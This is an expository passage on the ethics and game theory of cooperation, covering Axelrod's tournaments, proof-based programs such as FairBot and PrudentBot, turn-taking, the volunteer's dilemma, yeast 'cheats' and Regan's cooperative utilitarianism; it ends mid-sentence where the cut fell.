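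Anatol Rapoport's entry, tit for tat, was the simplest of the fourteen and won with an average of 504 points a match. Two programs that cooperated throughout a match would get 600 each. The top eight programs were all what Axelrod called "nice", meaning they were never the first to defect. The lowest of the eight averaged 472, and the best of the rest averaged 401.

Axelrod gave entrants to a second tournament a detailed analysis of these results and didn't tell them how long the matches would be. 63 programs competed, and tit for tat won again. He attributed its success to being nice, retaliating, forgiving and being easy to understand.

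Tit for tat can't outscore its partner in a match, because it defects only after the partner has. It won overall because its partners tended to do well too, while many of the more aggressive programs ended up in mutual defection with each other. Axelrod's advice to "be nice" means not defecting first. An unconditional cooperator is also nice, but it lacks the retaliation that he considered equally important.

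*Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (Knight, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) reports 25,000 repetitions of the tournament, run with the surviving Fortran code. Tit for tat won about 63% of them, so its original win owed only a little to luck. Most of the remaining wins went to a more elaborate relative of it by Otto Borufsen. The field also suited tit for tat. The entries cooperated 75% of the time, probably because many entrants had read about the first tournament and designed programs that would cooperate well with tit for tat. When Knight and colleagues added 209 newer strategies, tit for tat dropped out of the top 16. The new leaders cooperated with one another but appeared to exploit weaker programs.

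### Does "be nice" survive?

Amnon Rapoport and colleagues used the scores from the first tournament to work out what would have happened under different rules. They divided the fifteen programs into three groups of five, sent the winner of each group to a final, and repeated this for all 756,756 possible divisions. Tit for tat reached the final more often than any other program but won only 11.0% of the time. The original runner-up won 30.0%, and the program that had come sixth won 24.8%. Together, the nice programs won 99.7% of the time.

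This seems to be strong support for being nice and weak support for tit for tat in particular, but the two most successful programs were apparently nice only until the end of the match. Against tit for tat, each got 600 points to its 595, which is exactly the result of cooperating for 198 rounds and defecting in the last two, when retaliation can hardly hurt. Those two defections were enough to beat tit for tat in a final against other nice programs, where everyone cooperates until the last rounds and a few points decide the winner.

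A tournament's ranking also depends on what is counted. If the winner were the program that outscored the most partners, tit for tat would come last, with no wins. But counting wins is a poor way to judge outcomes, because a player can outscore a partner by making both of them worse off. Rapoport and colleagues also suspect that tit for tat would lose its lead if the gain from a lone defection were much larger. They didn't run that tournament, but they cite simulations by Kretz in which different payoffs produced different winners.

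*Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies* (Glynatsi, Knight and Harper, 2024) reports the largest test, about 45,600 tournaments with random selections from 195 strategies. Some tournaments had a fixed number of rounds, some ended each match at random, and some included noise, which occasionally flipped a player's move. No strategy did best in all of them.

In the standard tournaments, with fixed lengths and no noise, strategies that cooperated more tended to finish higher, with a moderate correlation of about 0.32. Continuing to cooperate after both players had just cooperated correlated more strongly with finishing higher, at about 0.50. Strategies that cooperated right after a betrayal or after mutual defection tended to finish lower. In tournaments with noise, strategies that cooperated more overall tended to do worse.

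Glynatsi and colleagues recommend being nice only in settings without noise or with long matches. Their other advice includes retaliating and being "a little bit envious". They also recommend adjusting to how much everyone else cooperates, because winners in most types of tournament cooperated about as often as the average entrant. These findings are correlations, so they don't show that a strategy would improve by copying one feature of the winners. Ten of the top fifteen strategies in the standard tournaments had also been trained against programs from the same collection, which gave them an advantage.

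Being nice worked worst in short matches. *A meta analysis of tournaments and an evaluation of performance* (Glynatsi and Knight, 2020), an earlier version of the study, included matches with any chance of ending after each round, however high. The strategy that always defects typically finished in the top 2% of those tournaments. When Glynatsi and Knight kept only the matches where that chance was less than 10%, defectors no longer dominated.

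These tournaments all reward a program for its own points, so they are evidence about what benefits the player, not directly about what is best for everyone. A team from Southampton University exploited this difference in a 2004 tournament that allowed several entries per person. It submitted 60 programs that recognised one another and colluded to raise one member's score, and its programs took the top three places. They cooperated in the ordinary sense, by helping team-mates win, but they could do this without raising the total score of all the players.

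### What repetition makes possible

If a game continues indefinitely and the players care enough about later rounds, any pair of average payoffs the game can produce can result from a Nash equilibrium, provided each player gets more than they could guarantee for themselves. Game theorists call this the folk theorem because it was common knowledge among them before anyone published it. In the matrix with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player can guarantee 1 by defecting, so an average of 3 each qualifies. The players can sustain that average if each will cooperate until the other defects, and then defect in every later round. If there is an even chance of another round each time, the match lasts two rounds on average, and cooperating brings an expected 6. Defecting at once brings 5 and then an expected 1, which is also 6. With any higher chance of continuing, cooperating brings more.

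But the theorem allows many other outcomes. Permanent mutual defection is still an equilibrium. Another equilibrium has both players cooperating in odd rounds and Column alone defecting in even rounds, backed by the same threat. Row then averages 1.5 and Column 4. Column exploits Row half the time, but Row still does better than the 1 per round it would get from permanent mutual defection. Repetition therefore makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. Cooperation is not even possible if both players know which round is last and are certain of each other's self-interest. They defect in the last round, so they have nothing to lose by defecting in the one before, and so on back to the start.

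### Conditional cooperation in a single game

Tit for tat copies the other player's previous move. A game played once has no previous move, so a conditional cooperator has to rely on what it can expect the other player to do.

One argument for cooperating relies on the players being alike. If both are fully rational and face the same situation, they should make the same choice. Each can then rule out the outcomes in which only one defects. Mutual cooperation gives each player 3 and mutual defection gives each 1, so both should cooperate. Douglas Hofstadter called this "superrationality". *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) traces the argument to Anatol Rapoport in the 1960s.

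The usual objection is that my choice doesn't cause yours, so I get more by defecting whatever you have already decided. A superrational player replies that this reasoning would lead you to defect as well. Decision theorists still disagree about whether the reply works, but it clearly requires the two players' reasoning to be closely linked. Similar intelligence may not be enough. Hofstadter tested the idea in 1983 by asking twenty friends to choose one move each, to be played against all nineteen others. Fourteen defected. With payoffs of $5, $3, $1 and $0, each defector got $43 and each of the six cooperators got $15. If everyone had cooperated, each would have got $57.

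Superrationality also gives no reason to cooperate with someone who reasons differently. That includes an unconditional cooperator, who will cooperate anyway.

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier compares a *straightforward maximiser*, who always does what benefits them most, with a *constrained maximiser*, who cooperates with people they expect to cooperate and defects on the rest. He argues that it is rational to become a constrained maximiser, because other constrained maximisers will then cooperate with you. This argument relies on people's ability to read each other's characters. Donald Regan's rule, to cooperate with whoever else is willing, is similar but aims at the best outcome for everyone.

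If people could see each other's dispositions perfectly, the argument would be easy, because constrained maximisers would get 3 from each other and straightforward maximisers would get 1 from everyone. Gauthier assumes only that people are "translucent", meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than by guessing but not infallibly. To see what the argument then requires, suppose that half the population are constrained maximisers, who recognise each other 90% of the time and otherwise both defect. Suppose also that a straightforward maximiser fools a constrained one 20% of the time.

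- A constrained maximiser averages 2.8 with their own kind and 0.8 with the others, which makes 1.8 overall.
- A straightforward maximiser averages 1.8 with constrained maximisers and 1 with their own kind, which makes 1.4 overall.

If the deception works 40% of the time instead, the averages become 1.7 and 1.8, and the straightforward maximiser does better. Gauthier's argument therefore depends on how good people are at spotting cheats. It is also an argument for becoming a certain kind of person, and critics object that once the other player has decided to trust you, you still do better by defecting. Gauthier has to say that it can be rational to keep to a disposition even when you would gain by breaking it.

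Peter Danielson, in *Artificial Morality* (1992), wrote agents of this kind as computer programs that could inspect each other's principles before moving. He found a weakness in the conditional cooperator, which cooperates with anyone who will cooperate with it, including unconditional cooperators that would have cooperated anyway. Danielson's *reciprocal cooperator* cooperates only when its own cooperation is needed to secure the other's. It cooperates with conditional cooperators and with its own kind but defects on unconditional cooperators, and so gets 5 from them where the conditional cooperator gets 3. Danielson concluded that it was the more rational agent, but it is harder to say whether it is also the more moral one.

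### FairBot and PrudentBot

The same difference appears, with proofs, in work on programs that read each other's source code. Each player submits a program, which receives the other program's code and then makes a single move. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues defend this setup in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner’s Dilemma via Löb’s Theorem* as the limiting case of a common situation, since people and organisations that deal with each other usually know something about each other.

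The simplest conditional program, CliqueBot, cooperates only if the other program's code is identical to its own. Nobody can exploit it, and two copies cooperate. But *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that even adding a comment to one copy, which doesn't change how it plays, makes the other defect.

FairBot bases its choice on what the other program will do rather than how its code is written. It searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. If its proof system proves only true statements, FairBot can never cooperate with a program that defects against it.

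It is not obvious what two FairBots should do, since each seems to be waiting for a proof about the other. They cooperate, because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. It applies to a formal system, such as the standard axioms of arithmetic, that can express statements about its own proofs. If the system proves "if X is provable, then X is true" for some statement X, then it proves X. The argument has three steps:

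1. Let X be the statement that both FairBots cooperate.
2. If X is provable, each FairBot will find a proof that the other cooperates, and so will cooperate itself. The system can verify this by examining the code, so it proves that if X is provable, then X is true.
3. By Löb's theorem, the system proves X. Both FairBots therefore find the proofs they need, and they cooperate.

Unlike CliqueBots, they do so even if their authors used different programming languages.

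CooperateBot is a program that always cooperates, so it is very easy to prove that it will cooperate with FairBot. FairBot finds this proof and cooperates, without checking whether CooperateBot's cooperation depends on anything.

PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove both that the other program will cooperate with it and that the other program would defect against DefectBot, which always defects. It therefore defects against CooperateBot, which cooperates even with DefectBot. Barasz and colleagues prove that PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with another PrudentBot, and that no other program can exploit it.

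The second test needs a slightly stronger set of axioms. To show that FairBot defects on DefectBot, PrudentBot must show that arithmetic contains no proof that DefectBot cooperates. If arithmetic were inconsistent, it would prove every statement, including that one. Kurt Gödel showed that arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, so PrudentBot runs this test in a system that adds the consistency of arithmetic as an axiom.

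Here is what each program gets in a single game with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0:

| | Against CooperateBot | Against DefectBot | Against FairBot | Against PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| **DefectBot** | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **FairBot** | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| **PrudentBot** | 5 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

PrudentBot does at least as well as the other three against every program here. But no program does best against all possible partners, because someone can always write a partner that punishes it. Barasz and colleagues give the example of TrollBot, though they doubt that anything like it would arise naturally. TrollBot cooperates only with programs that it can prove would cooperate with DefectBot, so it cooperates with CooperateBot and defects on PrudentBot.

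Real programs can't search through proofs of unlimited length. A FairBot with a limit on proof length still cooperates with CooperateBot if the limit allows the very short proof it needs, and two copies cooperate with each other if the limit is high enough. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, lists how high the limit must be as an open problem. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) presents computer-checked proofs of what many pairs of limited programs do, but leaves some pairs unresolved. The unresolved cases all depend on whether a system can show, within a given length, that a false statement has no short proof. PrudentBot's second test requires something of this kind when its partner is FairBot.

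Barasz and colleagues do not claim that intelligent agents will therefore cooperate in one-shot dilemmas. Their agents exchange code without error and may need impossibly long computations, and people can't read each other nearly as well.

### Is exploiting a cooperator an improvement?

When CooperateBot meets FairBot, each gets 3. When it meets PrudentBot, PrudentBot gets 5 and CooperateBot gets 0. The second outcome is better for PrudentBot, but the total is 5 instead of 6, and neither outcome is a Pareto improvement on the other. Social welfare is also lower in the second outcome if both players' payoffs count equally and nobody else is affected. The first outcome is also better under Leben's maximin rule, because the worst-off player gets 3 instead of 0. With payoffs like those in his Repugnant Prisoner's Dilemma, exploitation would raise the total, but the victim would still lose.

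Barasz and colleagues nevertheless think that PrudentBot is right to defect. They say that most things that cooperate regardless of what we do are nothing like the trusting person we might imagine CooperateBot to be. Their example is someone with a cold who is deciding whether to go out. Staying at home would protect other people. The cold virus also has a "choice", since it could mutate and make its host ill enough to go to hospital, where it would have a small chance of causing an outbreak, but it almost certainly won't mutate in this way. Given suitable payoffs, this is a prisoner's dilemma in which the virus plays CooperateBot. Reciprocating its cooperation would mean going out and infecting one's friends, which nobody thinks we should do.

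The example is convincing because the virus's gains count for nothing and the friends' illness counts for a lot, so "defecting" on the virus plainly raises social welfare. As with Yudkowsky's paperclip maximiser, this depends on who the partner is. It doesn't follow that we should defect on a trusting person, or on a simple program that acts for one. Barasz and colleagues acknowledge part of this in a footnote, where they say that someone who cared about viruses as much as about their healthy friends would have different payoffs and would no longer be in a prisoner's dilemma. That means the payoffs must already include whatever concern the player has for the partner. If they do, defecting is better by the player's own values, though someone with other values can still call it worse. If the payoffs are simply money or years of life, PrudentBot gains 2 by making someone else lose 3.

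A defender could instead appeal to the effect on a population. Among FairBots and CooperateBots, everyone gets 3. A newcomer who always defects averages 1 + 4a, where a is the share of CooperateBots, and so does better than everyone else if a is more than half. Among PrudentBots and CooperateBots, a defector never does better than the PrudentBots, because they also exploit CooperateBots and they cooperate with one another. The PrudentBots displace the CooperateBots. The average payoff falls to as little as 2.75 during this process and returns to 3 when the CooperateBots are gone.

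That benefit is real but limited, because FairBots would recover from the invasion too. The defectors get more than 1 only from CooperateBots, which lose ground to FairBots as long as any defectors remain. Once FairBots outnumber CooperateBots, they also outscore the defectors. PrudentBot spares the population a temporary invasion by defecting against the CooperateBots, as the invaders would have.

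## When fewer cooperators do better: taking turns and volunteering

An unconditional cooperator does badly because some partners defect. But even two players who can rely on each other completely may do better than by cooperating in every round. Suppose they repeatedly play this prisoner's dilemma, in which T is 10 and R is 4:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 4, 4 | 0, 10 |
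| **Row defects** | 10, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting is still the better reply to either move, and both players still prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Over ten rounds, the players could follow any of these plans:

| | Row's score | Column's score | Cooperative acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both always cooperate** | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| **They take turns at defecting** | 50 | 50 | 10 |
| **Both always defect** | 10 | 10 | 0 |

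All three versions of the cooperation-maximising rule lead to the first plan, but the second gives each player 10 more. Since both players gain, the second plan is a Pareto improvement on the first, whether or not Row's payoffs can be compared with Column's. This does require that each player can add up their own payoffs over time. Money can be added up this way because it can be saved, but ten meals today and none tomorrow may well be worse than four meals on both days.

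Leben's maximin rule, which picks the outcome whose worst-off person is best off, also favours taking turns if we apply it to the whole sequence, because 50 is more than 40. If we apply it to each round separately, it prefers 4 each to 10 and 0, and both players end up with 40. (In a match of only three rounds, one turn-taker would get 20 and the other 10, so maximin would prefer the 12 each that cooperation brings.)

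Taking turns is also easier to sustain here than mutual cooperation. Suppose both players will defect for ever once anyone departs from the plan. A player who breaks off mutual cooperation gains 6 at once, and the threat of permanent defection deters this only if the chance of another round is at least two-thirds. A turn-taker is tempted to defect only when it is their turn to cooperate. Defecting then gains them just 1 and loses them the 10 they would have had in the next round, so a one-in-nine chance of another round is enough to deter it.

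The players still have to settle who defects first. Lau and Mui (2011), in *Using turn taking to achieve intertemporal cooperation and symmetry*, study a strategy for players who cannot arrange this. Each player moves at random until their moves differ, and from then on they alternate. If each tosses a coin, it takes two rounds on average for their moves to differ.

Two tit-for-tat players would start taking turns only if one defected by mistake and they then retaliated alternately. Over ten rounds, a mistake in the first round leaves each player 5 points worse off with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, but 10 points better off with the payoffs in this section.

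### The condition that excludes this game

Mutual cooperation gives a lower total here because 2R is 8 and T + S is 10. Many authors exclude such games by definition, requiring 2R to exceed T + S, or at least to equal it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy names the weaker condition after Rapoport, Chammah and Axelrod, who used it.

The condition is convenient because it lets researchers judge how well a pair is doing by how often they cooperate. Without it, a pair who defect half the time might be failing to cooperate, or might have found something better than always cooperating.

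But it is a decision about which games to study, so it can't be evidence that cooperation is always best. Stark (2010) complains that games in which T + S is the highest total have received too little attention because much of the literature on cooperation leaves them out. These games include some versions of Deadlock. In the example from the first section, mutual defection gave each player 2, the highest average of any outcome. If T rises from 3 to 5 in that game, taking turns gives each player an average of 2.5, which is better than either mutual cooperation or mutual defection.

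If the players switch to cooperation one at a time, their total payoff starts at 2P, moves to T + S when one cooperates, and ends at 2R when both do. The condition 2R > T + S means that the second cooperator raises the total. With T = 10, R = 4, P = 1 and S = 0, the first cooperator raises the total by 8 and the second lowers it by 2.

When Bill and Rose exchange caps, each gift raises the total by 2 whether or not the other person gives, because Bill's cap is worth the same to Rose either way. The encyclopedia's entry shows that every exchange of this kind satisfies the condition. The condition fails when one person's contribution makes another's useless or harmful. Two farmers on a canal might be in that position if a full flow waters a field properly while a half flow mostly soaks into the ditch. They would do better taking the whole flow on alternate days than taking half each every day.

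Neill argues in *Cooperation and Coordination in the Turn-Taking Dilemma* that many real situations are like this, and that players who are willing to cooperate must also coordinate a precise pattern of moves and keep it up when mistakes occur.

### The best share of cooperators

Taking turns requires partners who meet repeatedly and keep track. Suppose instead that strangers from a large population pair up at random and play once, and that a share x of them cooperate. Both members of a pair cooperate with probability x², exactly one does with probability 2x(1 − x), and neither does with probability (1 − x)². The three kinds of pair have totals of 2R, S + T and 2P, so the average payoff per person is

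G(x) = Rx² + (S + T)x(1 − x) + P(1 − x)²

Multiplying this out gives

G(x) = P + (S + T − 2P)x − (S + T − R − P)x²

When S + T is greater than R + P, this curve rises to a peak and then falls. Its slope is S + T − 2P − 2(S + T − R − P)x, which is zero at

x* = (S + T − 2P) / (2(S + T − R − P))

With payoffs of 10, 4, 1 and 0, x* is 8/10. The average payoff is 4.2 when 80% of people cooperate and 4 when everyone does. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the formula gives 1.5. A share can't exceed 1, so the average rises all the way to full cooperation. *Analysis of Multilevel Replicator Dynamics for General Two-Strategy Social Dilemmas* (Cooney, 2019) shows that a mixture of cooperators and defectors is best in a prisoner's dilemma exactly when 2R is less than T + S, which is the same condition as before.

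The gain of 0.2 is much smaller than the gain of 1 from taking turns, because random pairing matches most cooperators with each other and a few defectors with each other. It is also uneven, since at 80% cooperation a cooperator averages 3.2 and a defector 8.2. If the same people always cooperate, they average less than the 4 they would get under full cooperation, so full cooperation is better by the maximin standard. This objection doesn't apply if each person decides at random before every game, cooperating 80% of the time, because everyone can then expect 4.2. Kuhn and Moresi identified this possibility, and the encyclopedia calls a prisoner's dilemma "pure" if it doesn't arise.

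A population also won't necessarily reach the best mixture. Defectors outscore cooperators, so if people copy whoever does well, cooperation declines. Cooney models a population of groups in which defectors spread within each group while groups with a high average payoff replace the others. When a mixture is best for a group, the population in this model settles at a smaller share of cooperators than the best one, however strong the competition between groups.

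His earlier paper, *The Replicator Dynamics for Multilevel Selection in Evolutionary Games* (2018), gives some support to the case for maximising cooperation. In the family of games it analyses, the population's long-run average payoff never exceeds that of a group made up entirely of cooperators, even when a mixture of cooperators and defectors would do better. People who can agree on such a mixture, or on taking turns, don't face that limit.

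### When one volunteer is enough

Five flatmates have lost their electricity. The company will restore it as soon as anyone reports the fault, but reporting it means a long wait on the phone. Each flatmate gains 10 if the power comes back, and each one who calls loses 4 in time and annoyance. *Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) introduced games of this kind to model the "diffusion of responsibility" that can leave a crowd of bystanders doing nothing.

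| Callers | Each caller gets | Each non-caller gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | – | 0 | 0 |
| **1** | 6 | 10 | 46 |
| **2** | 6 | 10 | 42 |
| **5** | 6 | – | 30 |

If calling counts as cooperating, maximising cooperation means that all five call. Going from five callers to one would be a Pareto improvement, since the remaining caller still gets 6 and the other four go from 6 to 10.

Unlike the prisoner's dilemma, this game has no move that is better whatever the others do. A self-interested flatmate would rather call than sit in the dark, but would rather someone else called. It is therefore a Nash equilibrium for exactly one flatmate to call. If the flatmates can talk, they can draw up a rota, and each will then average 9.2 over five power cuts.

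If they can't talk, they may all call with the same probability p. Each person's expected payoff is then 10(1 − (1 − p)⁵) − 4p. A small increase in p raises the first term at a rate of 50(1 − p)⁴ and raises 4p at a rate of 4. The payoff is highest when these rates are equal, which happens when (1 − p)⁴ is 0.08, so the best p is about 0.47.

Self-interest leads to a lower figure. A flatmate who calls is sure to get 6. One who doesn't call gets 10 if at least one of the other four does, for an expected payoff of 10(1 − (1 − p)⁴). The two payoffs must be equal, because otherwise everyone would prefer the same move and p could not stay between 0 and 1. They are equal when (1 − p)⁴ is 0.4, which makes p about 0.20.

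| | Probability of calling | Chance that nobody calls | Expected payoff each |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Self-interest** | 0.20 | 32% | 6 |
| **Best shared probability** | 0.47 | 4% | 7.7 |
| **Cooperation-maximising rule** | 1 | 0% | 6 |

The rule does no better than self-interest. Self-interested flatmates often stay in the dark, while flatmates who follow the rule waste four phone calls. The two losses must be equal, because self-interested players mix their choices only when not calling is worth the same as calling, which guarantees 6. "Everyone volunteer" is therefore not an adequate rule by Leben's own test, which requires an outcome that everyone prefers to the result of selfish play.

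A flatmate who asked Loke's question, "What would I want everyone to do?", would call with probability 0.47. Diekmann suggests that this sort of "superrational" reasoning might be a way out, but notes that it doesn't produce an equilibrium. If the other four each call with probability 0.47, the fifth flatmate can expect 9.2 by not calling and 6 by calling.

The rule does much better when failure would be a disaster. If each person gained 1,000 instead of 10, the best probability would be about 0.83, and using it would beat universal volunteering by only about half a unit per person. That is why "always call an ambulance" is good advice. The rule does worse in larger groups. With ten flatmates and the original numbers, the best probability falls to about 0.30, but all ten would still call under the rule.

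How much this matters depends on how common such situations are. *Cooperation as a volunteer's dilemma and the strategy of conflict* argues that researchers usually model public goods as a many-player prisoner's dilemma, although many cases are closer to a volunteer's dilemma. Every contribution helps in a many-player prisoner's dilemma, as with the pot of money that the banker triples, whereas a certain number of volunteers is enough in a volunteer's dilemma.

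### Yeast that grow best with some "cheats"

The snowdrift game is a borderline case. Two drivers are stuck behind a snowdrift. Clearing it is worth b to each driver and takes a total effort of c, which they split if both shovel. Each then gets b − c/2. If only one shovels, that driver gets b − c and the other gets b. If neither shovels, both get 0. The total is 2b − c whether one or both shovel, so 2R = T + S. A second shoveller doesn't lower the total because the two share the same work, whereas a second caller in the volunteer's dilemma repeats the work of the first.

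In a population whose members pair up at random, the average payoff in the snowdrift game is highest when everyone shovels, since that leaves no pair stuck. Biologists had used the game to describe yeast, so they expected yeast populations to do best without "cheats". In *A Mixture of "Cheats" and "Co-Operators" Can Enable Maximal Group Benefit*, MacLean, Fuentes-Hernandez and colleagues (2010) found that a yeast population can do best with a mix of cheats and cooperators.

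Most wild yeast strains secrete an enzyme, invertase, that breaks table sugar (sucrose) into glucose and fructose, which the cells use more efficiently. Neighbouring cells can take up much of this glucose and fructose. About one strain in ten secretes no invertase but still consumes the glucose. Biologists call the producers "cooperators" and the non-producers "cheats".

MacLean and colleagues first checked that invertase producers could be called cooperators and non-producers cheats. They grew two strains, identical except that only one made invertase, together on glucose alone, where invertase is useless. The non-producers had a 4% fitness advantage, so making invertase is a burden. When each strain grew separately on sucrose, producers doubled 0.56 times an hour and non-producers 0.46 times, so a population of producers grows faster than one of cheats.

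They then put mixtures of the two strains on plates of sucrose, varying the starting share of producers, and counted the cells once the sugar ran out. The population was largest when both strains were present. A hump-shaped curve fitted the counts significantly better than a straight line.

Their explanation relies on a mathematical model built from the known chemistry of yeast, and has three parts:

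- Yeast burn glucose wastefully when there is a lot of it. A population of producers releases a large burst of glucose and grows fast but inefficiently. With a few non-producers in the mixture, the glucose comes more slowly and lasts longer. With too few producers, most cells have to take in sucrose directly, which is also inefficient.
- Producers respond to the level of glucose, not sucrose, so they go on making invertase after the sucrose has gone. MacLean and colleagues compare this to shovelling snow from a road that is already clear.
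- The cells stay where they land, so they don't all get an equal share of the sugar.

In the model, a population of pure producers did best again when any one of these features was removed. Experiments supported two of the three predictions. The mixture lost its advantage with very little sucrose, where glucose never becomes abundant enough for cells to waste, and in well-shaken flasks, where the cells shared the sugar more equally. The second feature was harder to test because nobody could easily make the yeast respond to sucrose instead.

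Producers outgrew non-producers when producers were rare and lost ground when they were common. MacLean and colleagues estimated that the population would settle at around 38% to 46% producers, depending on how well they mixed the strains. In the model, that mixture has a higher yield than producers alone, but a lower yield than the best possible mixture.

The yeast result shows that the condition that 2R is greater than T + S can fail in real organisms, not only in games with invented payoffs. The result depends on laboratory conditions, though, and a larger yeast population is not a moral good. MacLean and colleagues point out that a mixture of cooperators and non-cooperators can be best in a snowdrift-like game only if T + S is greater than 2R. They suggest that wasting plentiful resources and helping when it is no longer useful are both common well beyond yeast.

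They also doubt that "cooperation" is the right word for making invertase when more of it leaves everyone worse off. *Reconciling ecology and evolutionary game theory or “When not to think cooperation”* (2025) goes further, arguing that the label misled researchers. About 99% of the glucose diffuses away from the cell that makes it, so making invertase seemed to help other cells and harm the producer, and theory predicted that cheats would drive out producers. In laboratory experiments the two coexisted, largely because the 1% that producers keep gives them the advantage when they are rare.

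### Is taking turns a way of cooperating?

A defender of the claim will say that turn-takers are cooperating, since each gives up 4 in some rounds so that the other can have 10, and trusts the other to do the same next time. Flatmates with a rota are cooperating too, and much better than five people who all phone the same company. On this view, these examples show only that game theorists apply the label "cooperate" to the wrong action.

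This is a fair description of how people use the word, and Lau and Mui describe turn-taking as cooperation over time. But it changes the claim by making cooperation a feature of the whole pattern of play, so the same move can be cooperative in one pattern and uncooperative in another. For example, defecting in an even round is cooperative only if it is that player's turn to defect.

Oye's test, that cooperation must contribute to a mutual gain, doesn't determine which pattern counts as full cooperation. Cooperating in every round passes it, since 4 each is better than the 1 each of mutual defection, and so does taking turns. To get the right answer, the defender has to say that players cooperate fully only when they follow the pattern with the best results. That pattern is cooperating every time if T is 5 and R is 3, taking turns if T is 10 and R is 4, and each calling with probability 0.47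 if there are five flatmates who can't talk.

As with Deadlock, the new definition removes the counterexample, since a worse outcome no longer counts as full cooperation. But it also stops the rule from guiding choice. To follow the rule, Row must first work out which pattern of play is best and then play its part in that pattern. Identifying the best pattern requires a standard for judging outcomes, such as total payoff or maximin, and the word "cooperation" doesn't supply one.

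A less drastic redefinition would make cooperation a matter of keeping to a shared plan, whatever the plan is. This would forbid a turn-taker to defect out of turn or a flatmate to skip their day on the rota. But it wouldn't help players choose the better plan. Two players who agree to cooperate in every round, and do so, are just as cooperative by this definition as two who agree to take turns and do so, even though taking turns would give each of them 10 more.

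## Two agents who must match each other's choice

When players take turns or volunteer, the best outcome includes some defection. In other cases, the best outcome is for everyone to cooperate, but if only one player cooperates, the result is worse than if no one does. Regan uses an example of this kind throughout *Utilitarianism and Co-operation* (1980).

Two agents, Whiff and Poof, each have a button they can push or leave alone. Neither can influence the other's choice. The numbers measure how good each outcome is overall.

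| | Poof pushes | Poof doesn't push |
|---|---|---|
| **Whiff pushes** | 10 | 0 |
| **Whiff doesn't push** | 0 | 6 |

Each cell has only one number because Whiff and Poof are not competing. If both want the best overall result, neither is tempted to exploit the other, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma both would be. If pushing counts as cooperating, mutual cooperation is plainly the best outcome, yet two well-meaning agents can still fail to reach it.

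### What each rule requires

All three versions of the cooperation-maximising rule require Whiff to push the button. So does a more sensible rule, "do your part in the best joint plan", since the best plan is for both to push. If both follow this rule, they get 10. But if Poof doesn't push, they get 0 if Whiff pushes and 6 if Whiff doesn't. A lone cooperator here makes the outcome worse and benefits nobody, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a lone cooperator at least benefits the defector.

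The usual alternative is act utilitarianism, under which an act is right if nothing else the agent could do would have better consequences, given what everyone else does. Whiff is right not to push if Poof doesn't, and vice versa, so both can act rightly and stay at 6.

Suppose Whiff thinks Poof will push with probability q. Pushing then has an expected value of 10q, and not pushing has an expected value of 6(1 − q). Pushing is better when q is above 6/16, or 0.375, so Whiff should push if the odds are even. But if each agent thinks the other has only a 30% chance of pushing, neither will push. Each will have chosen the option with the higher expected value and correctly judged that the other was unlikely to push.

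The philosopher J. L. Mackie thought that two rational, well-meaning people who knew all this would choose the best pair of actions. Regan agrees that they obviously should, but replies that act utilitarianism isn't what makes it obvious, since they would also satisfy that theory if neither pushed a button.

Another suggestion is that Whiff and Poof are in identical positions, so whatever is right for one is right for the other, and they should both push. Regan answers with a case where the outcome is worth 3 if both push, 4 if exactly one does, and 0 if neither does. If they must do the same thing, they should both push and get 3, but the best outcome requires only one of them to push.

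Crediting each person with a share of what the group achieves doesn't help either. Suppose a benefit requires at least 60 of 100 people to take part, and anyone who doesn't can do 1 unit of good elsewhere.

- If the benefit is worth 110 and 99 people are already taking part, the last person would earn a hundredth of it, or 1.1, by joining. They should therefore join, although the group already has 39 people more than it needs.
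- If the benefit is worth 50 and 59 people are taking part, one more person would earn a sixtieth of it, which is less than 1. They should therefore stay away, although joining would secure all 50.

### Why judging acts alone isn't enough

Regan wants a theory to be *adaptable*, meaning that the people who satisfy it, however many there are, always produce the best results they can as a group, given how everyone else behaves. Satisfying a theory means doing what it requires, not just trying to.

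In the button case, an adaptable theory must guarantee the outcome worth 10 if both agents satisfy it. If only Whiff satisfies it, Whiff must match whatever Poof does. "Do your part in the best joint plan" meets only the first requirement, and act utilitarianism meets only the second.

Regan then argues that no theory can be adaptable if it is concerned only with which acts people do.

1. If Poof doesn't push, the best that Whiff can do is not to push. An adaptable theory guarantees that Whiff does this if Whiff satisfies it.
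2. There must be some act by which Whiff can satisfy the theory, and nothing except acts matters to it. So Whiff satisfies it simply by not pushing.
3. In the same way, if Whiff doesn't push, Poof satisfies it by not pushing.
4. If neither pushes, both therefore satisfy the theory and get only 6. An adaptable theory would have guaranteed 10, so this theory isn't adaptable.

The argument extends to many cases in which people are stuck in a worse pattern of behaviour even though each is doing the best they can given what the others do. Regan thinks voting, paying taxes and saving scarce resources can all be such cases.

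An adaptable theory must therefore require something besides an act, but the extra requirement needn't be sensible. One of Regan's examples requires each agent to push if the other does, and otherwise to leave the button alone while thinking of a larger number than the other is thinking of. They can't both think of the larger number, so they can't both satisfy the theory and stay at 6. Such a theory passes the test in this case, but it doesn't help anyone reach 10.

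In *Utilitarianism and Cooperation*, a critical notice of the book, Sobel (1985) points out that Regan never gives a general definition of theories concerned only with acts, so it is unclear whether the proof covers every earlier kind of utilitarianism. Another reviewer, Raymond Frey, had raised the same problem about R. M. Hare's two-level theory, but Sobel notes that Hare's theory is not adaptable anyway and was never meant to be.

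### Finding out who is willing

The theory that Regan proposes is *cooperative utilitarianism*. It requires each agent to cooperate with whoever else is cooperating, in order to produce the best results possible given how everyone else behaves. In outline, an agent should:

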